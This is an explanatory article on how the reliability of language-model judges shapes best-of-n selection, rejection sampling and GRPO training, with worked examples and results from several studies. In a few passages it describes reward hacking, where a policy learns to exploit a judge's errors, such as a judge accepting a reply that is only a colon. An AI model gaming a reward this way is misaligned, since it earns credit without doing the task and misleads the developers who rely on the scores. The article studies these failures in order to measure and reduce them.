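# How the reliability of a judge shapes best-of-n selection, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning from model feedback

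## How does a model's judgement become a training signal?

A large language model first learns to predict text from a vast collection of documents. Developers then train it to answer questions well, in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage runs in a loop. The model writes several answers to a prompt, something scores them, and the developers either give the user the best one or adjust the model to make answers like it more likely. For a sum or a computer program, a short script can score the answers by checking them against a known result or running tests. No script can determine whether medical advice is sound, and having people read millions of answers would cost too much, so developers often use a language model to score them, either a different one or a copy of the one in training.

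The model that writes the answers is the *policy*, a word from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and reward. The *judge* is any model whose verdict selects or rewards those answers. Since training follows the verdicts, a judge's mistakes can turn into the policy's habits. (People sometimes call a reward of this kind "model-based". The phrase refers to a model's judgement, and not to the learned models of an environment with which some reinforcement learning systems plan.)

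### One prompt, three procedures

In an invented example, a prompt asks for the sum of the first twenty odd numbers, which is 400. The policy writes four answers, and a judge without an answer key marks each between 0 and 1. Answer C adds the even numbers by mistake, but its derivation is neat, and the judge gives it the highest mark.

| Answer | Correct? | Judge's score | Best of four | Fine-tuning, pass mark 0.5 | Advantage from judge's scores | Advantage from correctness |
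|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 400, with working | yes | 0.6 | – | kept | +0.45 | +1 |
| B: 400, one line | yes | 0.4 | – | dropped | −0.45 | +1 |
| C: 420, neat derivation | no | 0.8 | chosen | kept | +1.34 | −1 |
| D: 210, no working | no | 0.2 | – | dropped | −1.34 | −1 |

The simplest way to use these scores is *best-of-n* selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Here the user receives 420. The policy doesn't change, so the error affects only that reply. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the method a form of reranking and notes that it depends on variety among the candidates, which often differ in wording but hardly in meaning.

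*Rejection sampling* strictly means drawing answers until one passes a threshold, but work on language models uses the term more loosely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it as a synonym for best-of-n, while the textbook reserves it for selection followed by fine-tuning, which is the usual sense in training. In that sense, developers collect the answers that passed, or only the top one for each prompt, and train the policy to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or part of one). With a pass mark of 0.5, A and C go into the training set and count equally, and B and D have no effect on training.

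The third procedure uses all four answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It measures each answer against the others in its group. If the judge gives G answers the rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. The four scores average 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.224, so C comes out at (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.224 = +1.34 and B at −0.45. Training then makes every token of an answer with a positive advantage more probable and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. Had the rewards followed correctness, A and B would each have had an advantage of +1, and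 C and D −1. As it is, the policy moves towards the wrong derivation three times as hard as towards the right one, and away from a correct answer whose only fault is brevity.

*DeepSeekMath* describes the last two procedures in the same terms. Both update the policy by summing, over the sampled tokens, the direction that makes each token more likely, multiplied by a coefficient. In fine-tuning on accepted samples, every accepted answer has the same positive coefficient and rejected answers contribute nothing. In GRPO, the coefficient varies with the reward and can be negative. GRPO did better when DeepSeek compared the two on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, which the paper credits to these graded coefficients. But a method that uses more of the information in the scores is also more affected by their errors, as the example suggests, since fine-tuning would only have ignored B.

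Plain rejection sampling draws one large batch of answers from the starting policy. GRPO keeps drawing answers from the policy as it changes, so a trick that earned a high score in one round turns up more often in the next. This difference is smaller when developers repeat rejection sampling over several rounds. In GRPO, if the judge gives all the answers in a group the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

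To keep the policy from drifting too far after high scores, developers usually add a *KL penalty*, a cost on moving its output distribution away from that of a reference model, often the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The quantity to maximise becomes

reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

in which KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the price. GRPO puts the penalty into the training loss rather than the reward, with the same purpose. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of chat models, gives two reasons for the penalty: it steadies training, and it reduces *reward hacking*, where the reward model's scores come out high and human ratings low. The price varies a good deal. DeepSeek set β at 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and at 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model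 trained to reason at length. How much protection the penalty buys is uncertain. In the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where a second, "gold" reward model stood in for the truth, it let the policy reach a higher judged score for the same divergence from the reference but brought no measurable gain in the gold score. Some recent experiments do without it, among them the training runs in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

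### The reward an answer gets and the reward it deserves

The last two columns of the table come from two different rewards. The *true reward* is the score an answer deserves under the designer's intent; the judged reward is the number that training actually uses. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, define the two basic errors from this gap. (A *verifier* is a judge, or a program, that accepts or rejects an answer as correct.) A false positive is a bad answer that the judge accepts, a false negative a good answer that it rejects. Their rates are conditional:

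false positive rate = P(judge accepts | answer is bad)

false negative rate = P(judge rejects | answer is good)

With a pass mark of 0.5, C is a false positive and B a false negative. An answer that reaches 400 through two mistakes that cancel out deserves full marks if only the final number matters, but accepting it is a false positive if the reasoning matters too. The same judge can therefore have two different error rates on the same answers, depending on what the designer wants to reward.

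We can predict little about training from the error rates alone, because equally frequent errors can have very different causes. A language model samples its verdict when it acts as a judge, so it may accept an answer on one call and reject it on the next. If the chance of such an error depends only on whether the answer is right, the errors are *random*, and the policy can learn nothing from them. Gupta and Joshi find that how much of the true signal remains despite these errors depends on a single factor, J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates.

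A *systematic* error depends on some property of the answer. For example, a checker that compares strings always rejects "0.5" when its answer key has "1/2". The policy can adapt to this error harmlessly by writing fractions.

A false positive is dangerous when it is tied to something the policy can learn to produce. For example, some language-model judges accept a reply that consists only of a colon. If a policy produces such replies often enough for training to reinforce them, it can earn reward without answering the question. Gupta and Joshi call such an error *exploitable*. A flaw that the policy never triggers in its own samples earns no reward and so has no effect on training, however obvious it is to someone looking for it.

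### From human comparisons to model verdicts

The practice of training against a learned judge of this kind took its modern form in 2017, and it began with people. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, wanted to teach simulated robots and players of Atari games to do things for which nobody could write down a reward. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. From the answers they fitted a *reward model*, a network that outputs a single score, by assuming that the score r predicts the choice:

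P(clip 1 beats clip 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the reward model scores one clip a point higher than another, people should prefer that clip about 73% of the time. The policy then trained on the reward model's scores while people continued to compare clips. People had to give feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The method allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person chose at random. It made no comparable allowance for errors in the reward model, although Christiano and colleagues noted that fresh feedback during training kept the policy from exploiting that model's weaknesses.

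The formula determines only the differences between scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. This is one reason GRPO, which subtracts the group's average score, suits such reward models.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied the scheme to language. It optimised summaries against reward models both by best-of-n, with n as high as 2,048, and by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO later simplified. At the same average reward, human readers judged summaries from the two methods about equally good, although the PPO policy had moved farther from its starting model.

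In 2022, researchers began to use a model to make the comparisons themselves. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic showed a language model pairs of replies to prompts designed to elicit harm, and asked which reply better satisfied one of around ten written principles. They then trained a reward model on these verdicts, mixed with human comparisons for helpfulness, and used its scores as the reward for the policy. For harmlessness, the reward model had therefore learned to imitate another model's interpretation of a written principle. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones that had learned harmlessness from human labels.

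Meta relied heavily on rejection sampling, and used nothing else in this stage for the first four versions of its *Llama 2* chat model. The largest model wrote several answers per prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the policy was trained to reproduce it. Meta added PPO only after those four versions. The smaller models were trained on the large model's selected answers, so the reward model's choices shaped them too. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes much the same procedure, with 10 to 30 answers per prompt over six rounds. For coding samples, Meta added a second judge, an earlier version of Llama 3, which gave each sample a 0 or a 1 for correctness and another for style. Only samples with both points stayed in the training data.

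By then, judges were being used to compare two answers, to score a single answer, and to accept or reject one. Comparisons can train a model that gives scores, and a threshold turns scores into decisions to accept or reject, but those decisions don't show how the accepted answers rank against each other.

### Where judges supply the reward today

*DeepSeek-R1* uses both rules and learned models to assign rewards. For mathematics, code and logic, rules check for a matching final answer, a program that passes its tests, or a correct format. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies hack such models in large-scale training. For general requests, which rules can't judge, it used two reward models. Between two phases of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek ran a round of rejection sampling and fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, according to the survey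 *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated).

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that one of its earlier models had compared. That earlier model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs whose average scores clearly differed. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. It trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training with the preference rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking, so DeepSeek used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final phase.

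Elsewhere the judge is often a general language model with instructions, and no one has trained it to be a reward model. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, at the data company Scale AI, compared several judges of this type. Each time OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored 16 answers per prompt, and a model with seven billion parameters learned from the scores through GRPO. In the simplest version the judge read the prompt and the answer and gave a mark from 1 to 10. In another it also had a reference answer to compare with. The remaining versions used a *rubric*, a list of criteria, which another language model had usually written for that particular prompt with the reference answer at hand. The judge checks the criteria one at a time and the reward is their weighted sum,

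r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", which an answer satisfies by avoiding a mistake, 0.9. Imagine a rubric with one of each, and an answer that meets the essential and the important criterion but is wordy and contains a piece of dangerous advice. It earns 1.7 / 2.9, or 0.59. If the judge overlooks the dangerous advice, the reward rises to 0.90. A rubric breaks one large judgement into small ones and so makes the mistake easier to find afterwards, but a mistake on a heavy criterion still goes straight into the reward.

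In a variant that did slightly better overall, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a policy trained this way on other prompts from the same set scored 35.9%, against 31.7% with the reference-answer judge and 23.9% with the bare 1-to-10 mark. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what this one judge rewards. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, gives better evidence because a right answer there hardly depends on a judge's opinion. The relative gain over the bare mark on that test was up to 7%. In the matching medical experiment, where the policies trained on medical questions from outside HealthBench, the relative gain on HealthBench was up to 31%.

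Rubric rewards have since spread to tasks with no answer key and, according to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), to mathematics, where they can penalise bad reasoning behind a correct result. The scale for scoring each criterion varies. The eight-billion-parameter judge in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* returns yes or no, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) adds "part", and *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, uses whole numbers from 0 to 4. Some judges are now themselves trained on other models' verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had several frontier models apply each rubric, took the median verdict on every criterion, and used reinforcement learning to train a smaller judge to match it before that judge rewarded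 any policy. Taking the median should remove errors made by a single frontier model, but it cannot remove errors that most of them share.

Selection and training can also happen in different parts of one system. DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes more than ten specialist models, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A single student model then learns to match their output distributions. An error that a specialist learned from its reward could reach the student this way, even though no judge is involved at that stage. For formal mathematics, the report describes a filter applied when the model is used. The model checks its own informal proofs and uses those that pass as guidance for a formal proof, which a strict proof checker then accepts or rejects. A false positive in the filter wastes computing time but cannot make a false theorem count as proved.

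Most open-ended tasks have no such safeguard. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses rubric judges on medical and scientific questions, both as the reward in GRPO, with eight answers per prompt, and as the selector in best-of-n. In both roles, the judge must rank several answers to the same question correctly.

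## Can a judge tell apart several answers to the same question?

Before relying on a judge, developers usually gather answers to many prompts, get a trusted score for each answer from people, an answer key or a stronger model, and measure how closely the judge's scores follow the trusted ones. They often report the result as a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. A judge can reach a seemingly usable correlation of 0.5 almost entirely by giving high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same prompt.

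### Separating the prompt from the answer

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, takes the two kinds of agreement apart by splitting every score into an average for the prompt and a residual for the answer:

judge's score: Sₓᵢ = μₓ + εₓᵢ

reference score: Oₓᵢ = μ′ₓ + ε′ₓᵢ

Sₓᵢ is the score the judge gives to answer i to prompt x. Oₓᵢ is the trusted score, which stands in for the true reward. The averages μₓ and μ′ₓ run over all the answers to that prompt, and the residuals εₓᵢ and ε′ₓᵢ are the distances of one answer from those averages. Because μₓ is the same for every candidate, it can't change which of them scores highest, so best-of-n depends only on the residuals. The same is true of GRPO, whose advantage formula subtracts the group's mean. (Filtering with a fixed pass mark is an exception. A judge that is generous to a whole prompt lets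 more of its answers into the training set.)

The overall correlation r mixes the two parts. Write b and b′ for the shares of the variance in the judge's and the reference scores that lie between prompts. Then Landesberg's decomposition comes to

r = r_between × √(b × b′) + r_within × √((1 − b) × (1 − b′))

where r_between is the correlation of the prompt averages and r_within the correlation of the residuals. If most of the variance lies between prompts, the second term is small whatever the judge does.

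Landesberg gives the example of a prompt with four answers whose true qualities are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. The judge gives all four the same score, so the system picks one at random and gets an expected quality of about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for a perfect judge. Adding a harder prompt, whose four answers are each 0.60 worse than the corresponding answer to the first, shows how such a judge can pass the usual check. If the judge gives 0.9 to every answer to the first prompt and 0.3 to every answer to the second, its scores don't help choose between the answers to either prompt, but across all eight answers they correlate with true quality at 0.96.

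The measure that registers this failure is *recovery*, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's selections achieve:

recovery = (Q_judge − Q_random) / (Q_best − Q_random)

Each Q is the average quality, over all prompts, of the answers chosen by the judge, at random, or with perfect knowledge. Recovery is zero in the example.

The number of answer pairs a judge orders correctly is a better guide to recovery than an overall correlation, but judges with the same number can still differ widely in recovery. Suppose one judge ranks the 0.90 answer first and the other three in reverse order. It orders three of the six pairs correctly, and its recovery is 100%. A second judge ranks the three weaker answers correctly but puts the 0.90 answer last. It also orders three pairs correctly, but it selects the 0.70 answer, which is worse than a random pick would be on average,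 so its recovery is −27%.

### A correlation of 0.47 and a recovery of 21%

Landesberg's main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge and 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people question chatbots and vote on their answers. Each prompt had four serious candidate answers. Two came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge read one answer at a time and scored it with a whole number from 0 to 100.

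The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all prompts and answers, but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The judge picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Its recovery was 21.0% (95% confidence interval 18.9% to 23.3%).

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Putting these shares into the formula above gives a within-prompt term of 0.27 × 0.22, or about 0.06. The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about prompts. If the judge's residuals had been pure noise, the usual check would still have shown a correlation of about 0.41, and a developer would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

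The judge also gave both answers the same score in 66.5% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in only 16%. For 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the highest score, so the choice between them was random.

Landesberg works out an idealised case in which the qualities and the judge's errors follow normal distributions and no scores tie. If the within-prompt correlation is ρ, an answer that the judge scores s standard deviations above average has an expected quality ρs standard deviations above average. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore yields, on average, a fraction ρ of the improvement that picking the best answer would yield, so recovery equals ρ. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.27, the judge should have recovered 27%. It recovered six points less, which Landesberg attributes to ties and to other ways in which real scores depart from the ideal.

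For best-of-four on data like these, Landesberg estimates that a judge needs a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42 to recover half of the possible gain, and 0.76 to recover three quarters. The estimates look optimistic at the lower end. By them, a correlation of 0.17 is enough to recover 25% of the gain, but GPT-5 recovered less than that with a correlation of 0.27.

Landesberg also ran five other judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts, and four of them recovered more than GPT-5 had in the main experiment:

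| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For all five judges, the overall correlation was higher than the within-prompt one. In this small group, a developer choosing by overall correlation would still have picked the right judge, so the usual check can be useful for comparing judges on the same data. But the developer couldn't use it to predict how much selection would gain. Within-prompt correlation isn't a complete guide either, since GPT-4.1-mini had a higher one than Claude Sonnet 4 but recovered slightly less.

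The choice of candidates can distort the result further. The dataset had a fifth answer to each prompt, written by a model instructed to be unhelpful. When Landesberg included it, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Both figures rose because the fifth answer added many easy comparisons; the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious answers. A test set that mixes good answers with obviously bad ones will overstate a judge's ability in the same way.

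Landesberg found a similar problem in mathematics, where quality is less a matter of taste than in open-ended chat. The test used 512 problems with 32 answers each, all marked right or wrong. Because the same model often solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next, 70% of the variance in the reference lay within prompts. This left less room for the overall correlation, 0.38, to exceed the within-prompt correlation, 0.30. Recovery was still only about 30%.

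Most of the candidates in the main experiment came from different policies or different instructions, whereas best-of-n and GRPO normally draw all their answers from one policy, and those answers are likely to be more alike. A pilot with four answers from a single Llama model, judged by GPT-4.1-mini, gave an overall correlation of 0.70 and a recovery of 2.2%. It had only 24 prompts and took its reference scores from GPT-5.2, so the exact figure means little, but it suggests that choosing among one policy's answers is harder. For the main experiment, Landesberg used the reference scores released with the data unchanged, so any mistakes in them count against the judge. Landesberg also trained no models, so the study measures the quality of selection but not how much a policy would learn from such scores.

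### Why the scores bunch together

GPT-5 used about 20 of the 101 available scores, which alone shouldn't have done much harm. In Landesberg's simulation of a judge with a fixed amount of noise, cutting a continuous scale to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while cutting it to five lowered recovery to 40.8%. The greater problem is probably that most answers to a prompt get the same few scores.

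Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, studied this bunching in 12 judge models, three of them trained specially for judging. The judges rated a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts. They saw one answer at a time, with no reference answer, and rated it ten times on a scale of 1 to 5 and again on a scale of 1 to 10. Preferred answers nearly always got high marks, often above 8 out of 10, but several of the strongest judges gave the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the judges having nothing to compare an answer with. Most answers from a modern language model are fluent and to the point, so they look good in isolation and get generous marks.

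The marks were also unstable. When the judges' output was sampled, even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent mark only 70% to 80% of the time, and others 40% to 50% of the time. If good and bad answers are one point apart on the scale, a one-point change can reverse their order. A developer can remove this variation by making the judge always output its most probable mark, but the marks will still be bunched together.

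A finer scale might seem the obvious cure. Girrbach and colleagues counted how often each judge agreed with GPT-4's preferences, once with ties counted as failures and once with ties counted as successes. From these two figures we can work out how often the judge tied, and how accurate it would be if a coin decided the ties:

| Judge and scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order | Accuracy with coin-flip ties |
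|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 5 | 50% | 43% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 3 70B, 1 to 10 | 61% | 27% | 12% | 75% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 17% | 69% | 14% | 51% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34% | 34% | 32% | 51% |

For the Llama model, the wider scale turned more ties into correct decisions than into wrong ones. For the InternLM model, it halved the ties but didn't improve the results, because the new decisions were right about as often as wrong. A high tie rate can therefore occur because a judge detects a difference that its scores are too coarse to express, or because it detects no difference, and a better way of asking will help only in the first case.

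Girrbach and colleagues try to get at the hidden differences by reading the probabilities behind the mark. A language model assigns a probability to each possible mark before it outputs one, and the average of the marks weighted by those probabilities is a score with decimals:

score = 1 × p(1) + 2 × p(2) + … + 10 × p(10)

Weighted scores can separate two answers that would both get an 8. If the judge puts 60% on 8, 30% on 9 and 10% on 7 for the first answer, and 60% on 8, 10% on 9 and 30% on 7 for the second, their weighted scores are 8.2 and 7.8. Averaging several sampled marks would also break many ties, but it would take several times as much computation. On pairwise benchmarks, weighted scores and a similar method, which uses the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether an answer is good, matched or beat ordinary marks for most of the judges, by up to five percentage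 points in average accuracy. Some judges did badly with these methods. Prometheus, a model trained specially for judging, failed because it didn't follow the altered instructions.

Developers sometimes also recalibrate a judge by fitting a curve that maps its scores onto the reference scores. This can improve the overall correlation a lot, but a curve that only rises leaves the highest score highest, so it can't change which answer wins. When Landesberg tried this on the five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average and recovery didn't improve. Letting the curve also depend on the length of the answer broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, but the judges then put fewer of the pairs in the right order.

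### Showing the judge two answers at once

The more direct remedy is to put two answers side by side and ask which is better. Landesberg tested this on 7,000 pairs of answers, again with GPT-5. The tie rate fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. If a tie counts as half right, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. (With two candidates, chance is right half the time, so recovery is roughly twice the accuracy minus one.)

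Those 7,000 pairs included 500 easy ones in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and these raise both figures. If we assume that both formats got all the easy pairs right and exclude them, recovery is roughly 15% for scoring and 58% for comparing, so comparing still does better. GPT-5 had also given equal scores to both answers in 3,662 pairs where the reference preferred one. When asked to compare those answers directly, it chose one in nearly every case and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could evidently tell apart many answers that it had scored equally.

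A choice among more than two answers is less straightforward. Comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls to the judge, which is 6 for four answers and 120 for sixteen. The verdicts can depend on the order in which the judge reads the answers, and they can also form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Landesberg's results for best-of-four point in different directions:

| Test | Judge | Recovery, scoring | Recovery, comparing |
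|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 pairs, best of two | GPT-5 | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| 3,741 prompts, best of four, few pairs compared | GPT-5 | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| 100 prompts, best of four, all pairs compared | GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| 40 prompts, best of four, all pairs compared | GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The large gain in the second row comes from incomplete data, since almost none of those prompts had comparisons for all six pairs, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory. The last two rows use complete sets of comparisons, and in them comparing answers did worse than scoring them and used at least about twice as many tokens. But those samples are small, at 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's recovery from plain scores was about 80% on the 40 prompts but 21% in the main experiment, so the levels in different rows can't be compared. It seems safest to conclude that comparison helps a capable judge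 choose between two answers, and that its benefit for larger groups is uncertain.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compares the formats using short factual descriptions of a simulated spacecraft's many attempts to land on the moon. Two Gemini models scored each description from 0 to 10, compared descriptions in pairs, and ranked whole groups at once. Accuracy is the share of 6,792 pairs that a model ordered the same way as the simulator's own reward, with ties counted as half right. The smaller model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was 57.1% accurate with scores, 64.3% with rankings and 65.2% with direct comparisons. The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash was 55.3% accurate with scores, 65.7% with rankings and 66.0% with direct comparisons.

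The stronger model was thus better at ranking the descriptions and worse at scoring them. It gave about half of the 2,046 descriptions either a 0 or a 9, so half of the pairs tied, while its rankings almost never produced ties. Ranking a group is also more practical because a single call orders all the answers, though Yu made two calls with the descriptions in different orders.

All these accuracies are modest, partly because the simulator's reward didn't quite match the goal in the judges' instructions. The instructions required the craft to come to rest on the pad. The simulator also required the engines to be off, so it gave no landing bonus to many craft that were standing still with their engines firing slightly. A judge that treated these landings as equal to the successful ones was applying its instructions sensibly. Both judges correctly ranked every pair in which only one craft had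 crashed.

When two outcomes were nearly equal in value, scoring, ranking and comparing were all close to chance. Comparing was 10 to 15 points more accurate when the difference was clearer. In best-of-n, mistakes about near-ties matter little, since picking an answer worth 0.69 over one worth 0.70 loses only 0.01. They can matter more in GRPO, which rescales each group's rewards and so can enlarge a tiny gap.

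### Differences that experts see and models miss

A judge can also fail to tell apart two answers that differ greatly in quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether language models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to questions such as why defences that score well in tests fail against new attacks. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's order an estimated 77% of the time.

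Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, at 60%. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none could be distinguished from guessing. With only 92 pairs, guessing can produce scores from about 40% to 60%, so even the best result is only narrowly above chance. Fable 5's score rose with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

Here the side-by-side format brought almost no benefit. Fable 5 reached 58% when it saw one proposal at a time and scored it to two decimal places. This fits the distinction between the two causes of ties, because a better format can only reveal differences that the judge has detected. Side-by-side judging also introduced order bias. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models with larger changes tended to do worse on the benchmark, even though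 Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders.

The models did worse when both proposals answered the same question, as they do in best-of-n and GRPO. Like the researchers, the models were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question. In their written justifications, they nevertheless based 42% of their predictions on this for same-question pairs, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 points, although there were only 18 such pairs. The models seem to have fallen back on the most visible difference between two otherwise similar texts, which the researchers had set aside.

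The human standard is itself uncertain, since the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion and without the filter for confidence. Baig and colleagues trace many of the disagreements to different expectations about how well a technique would work or different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility, and 17% to someone misreading the proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. The researchers and the model might both do better with more time. Today, though, a developer who used a model to choose between research proposals would be relying on a judge that picks the one experts prefer at most six times out of ten.

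## What do a judge's errors do to selection as more samples are drawn?

Most of the tests so far gave a judge two or four answers to choose from, but a developer can draw hundreds. A larger batch is more likely to contain both a good answer and a bad one that the judge overrates. Whether the larger batch leads to a better choice depends mostly on what kind of answer the judge scores highest.

### Accepting answers above a threshold

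The arithmetic is simplest when every answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, and rejection sampling draws answers until the judge's score for one of them reaches a threshold. Let T be the true positive rate, the share of correct answers that pass, and F the false positive rate. A single draw is correct and passes with probability Tp. It is wrong and passes with probability F(1 − p). The accuracy of the returned answer is therefore

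accuracy = Tp / (Tp + F(1 − p))

and the average number of draws is one divided by the chance that a draw passes:

cost = 1 / (Tp + F(1 − p))

When p = 0.3, a lenient threshold with T = 0.8 and F = 0.2 raises accuracy from 30% to 63% and takes 2.6 samples on average. A strict threshold for the same judge, with T = 0.3 and F = 0.02, raises accuracy to 87% but takes 9.6 samples. A plot of T against F over all of a judge's thresholds is its *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic, a term from signal detection).

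J, which equals T − F, falls from 0.60 at the lenient threshold to 0.28 at the strict one, although the strict one gives much better answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that accounts for this. Selection removes a share pJ / a of the policy's errors, where a is the chance that a draw passes. The strict threshold roughly halves J but cuts a from 0.38 to 0.10, so the share of errors removed rises from 47% to 81%.

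We can also write the accuracy formula in terms of odds:

odds of a correct answer after selection = (T / F) × p / (1 − p)

As the threshold rises, T and F both shrink towards zero, and accuracy depends on their ratio, which approaches the slope of the ROC curve at the origin. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that this slope limits accuracy. With a slope of 15 and p = 0.3, accuracy can't exceed 87%, however many samples the developer draws. On a harder question with p = 0.05, the limit for the same slope is 44%, because more of the samples are wrong. The exception is a judge that scores some correct answers above every wrong one. Its ROC curve starts above the origin, and a strict enough threshold gives perfect accuracy.

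### Why a small test cannot predict a large one

Best-of-n has no threshold, but the same curve determines its accuracy. Best-of-n fails when a wrong answer scores higher than the other n − 1 answers. Adding up that chance over all the scores a wrong answer can get, Dorner and colleagues obtain

accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ dF

where ψ(F) is the chance that a fresh answer scores below the threshold whose false positive rate is F. For n = 2 this reduces to

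accuracy = p + p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

where A is the area under the curve. The area equals the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Best-of-two thus depends on the judge's accuracy on pairs. As n grows, ψ(F)ⁿ⁻¹ becomes negligible except where F is close to zero, so only the corner of the curve near the origin still matters.

Three hypothetical judges show how much this can change the result. Each orders about 80% of the pairs correctly, and the policy is right 30% of the time. Answers not listed in the table all have the same low score, and ties are broken at random.

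| Judge | Highest scores go to | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 80% of correct and 20% of wrong answers, all tied | 30% | 43% | 55% | 63% | 63% |
| Cautious | 60% of correct answers and no wrong ones | 30% | 43% | 61% | 96% | 100% |
| Gullible | 2% of wrong answers, then 63% of correct ones | 30% | 43% | 60% | 78% | 41% |

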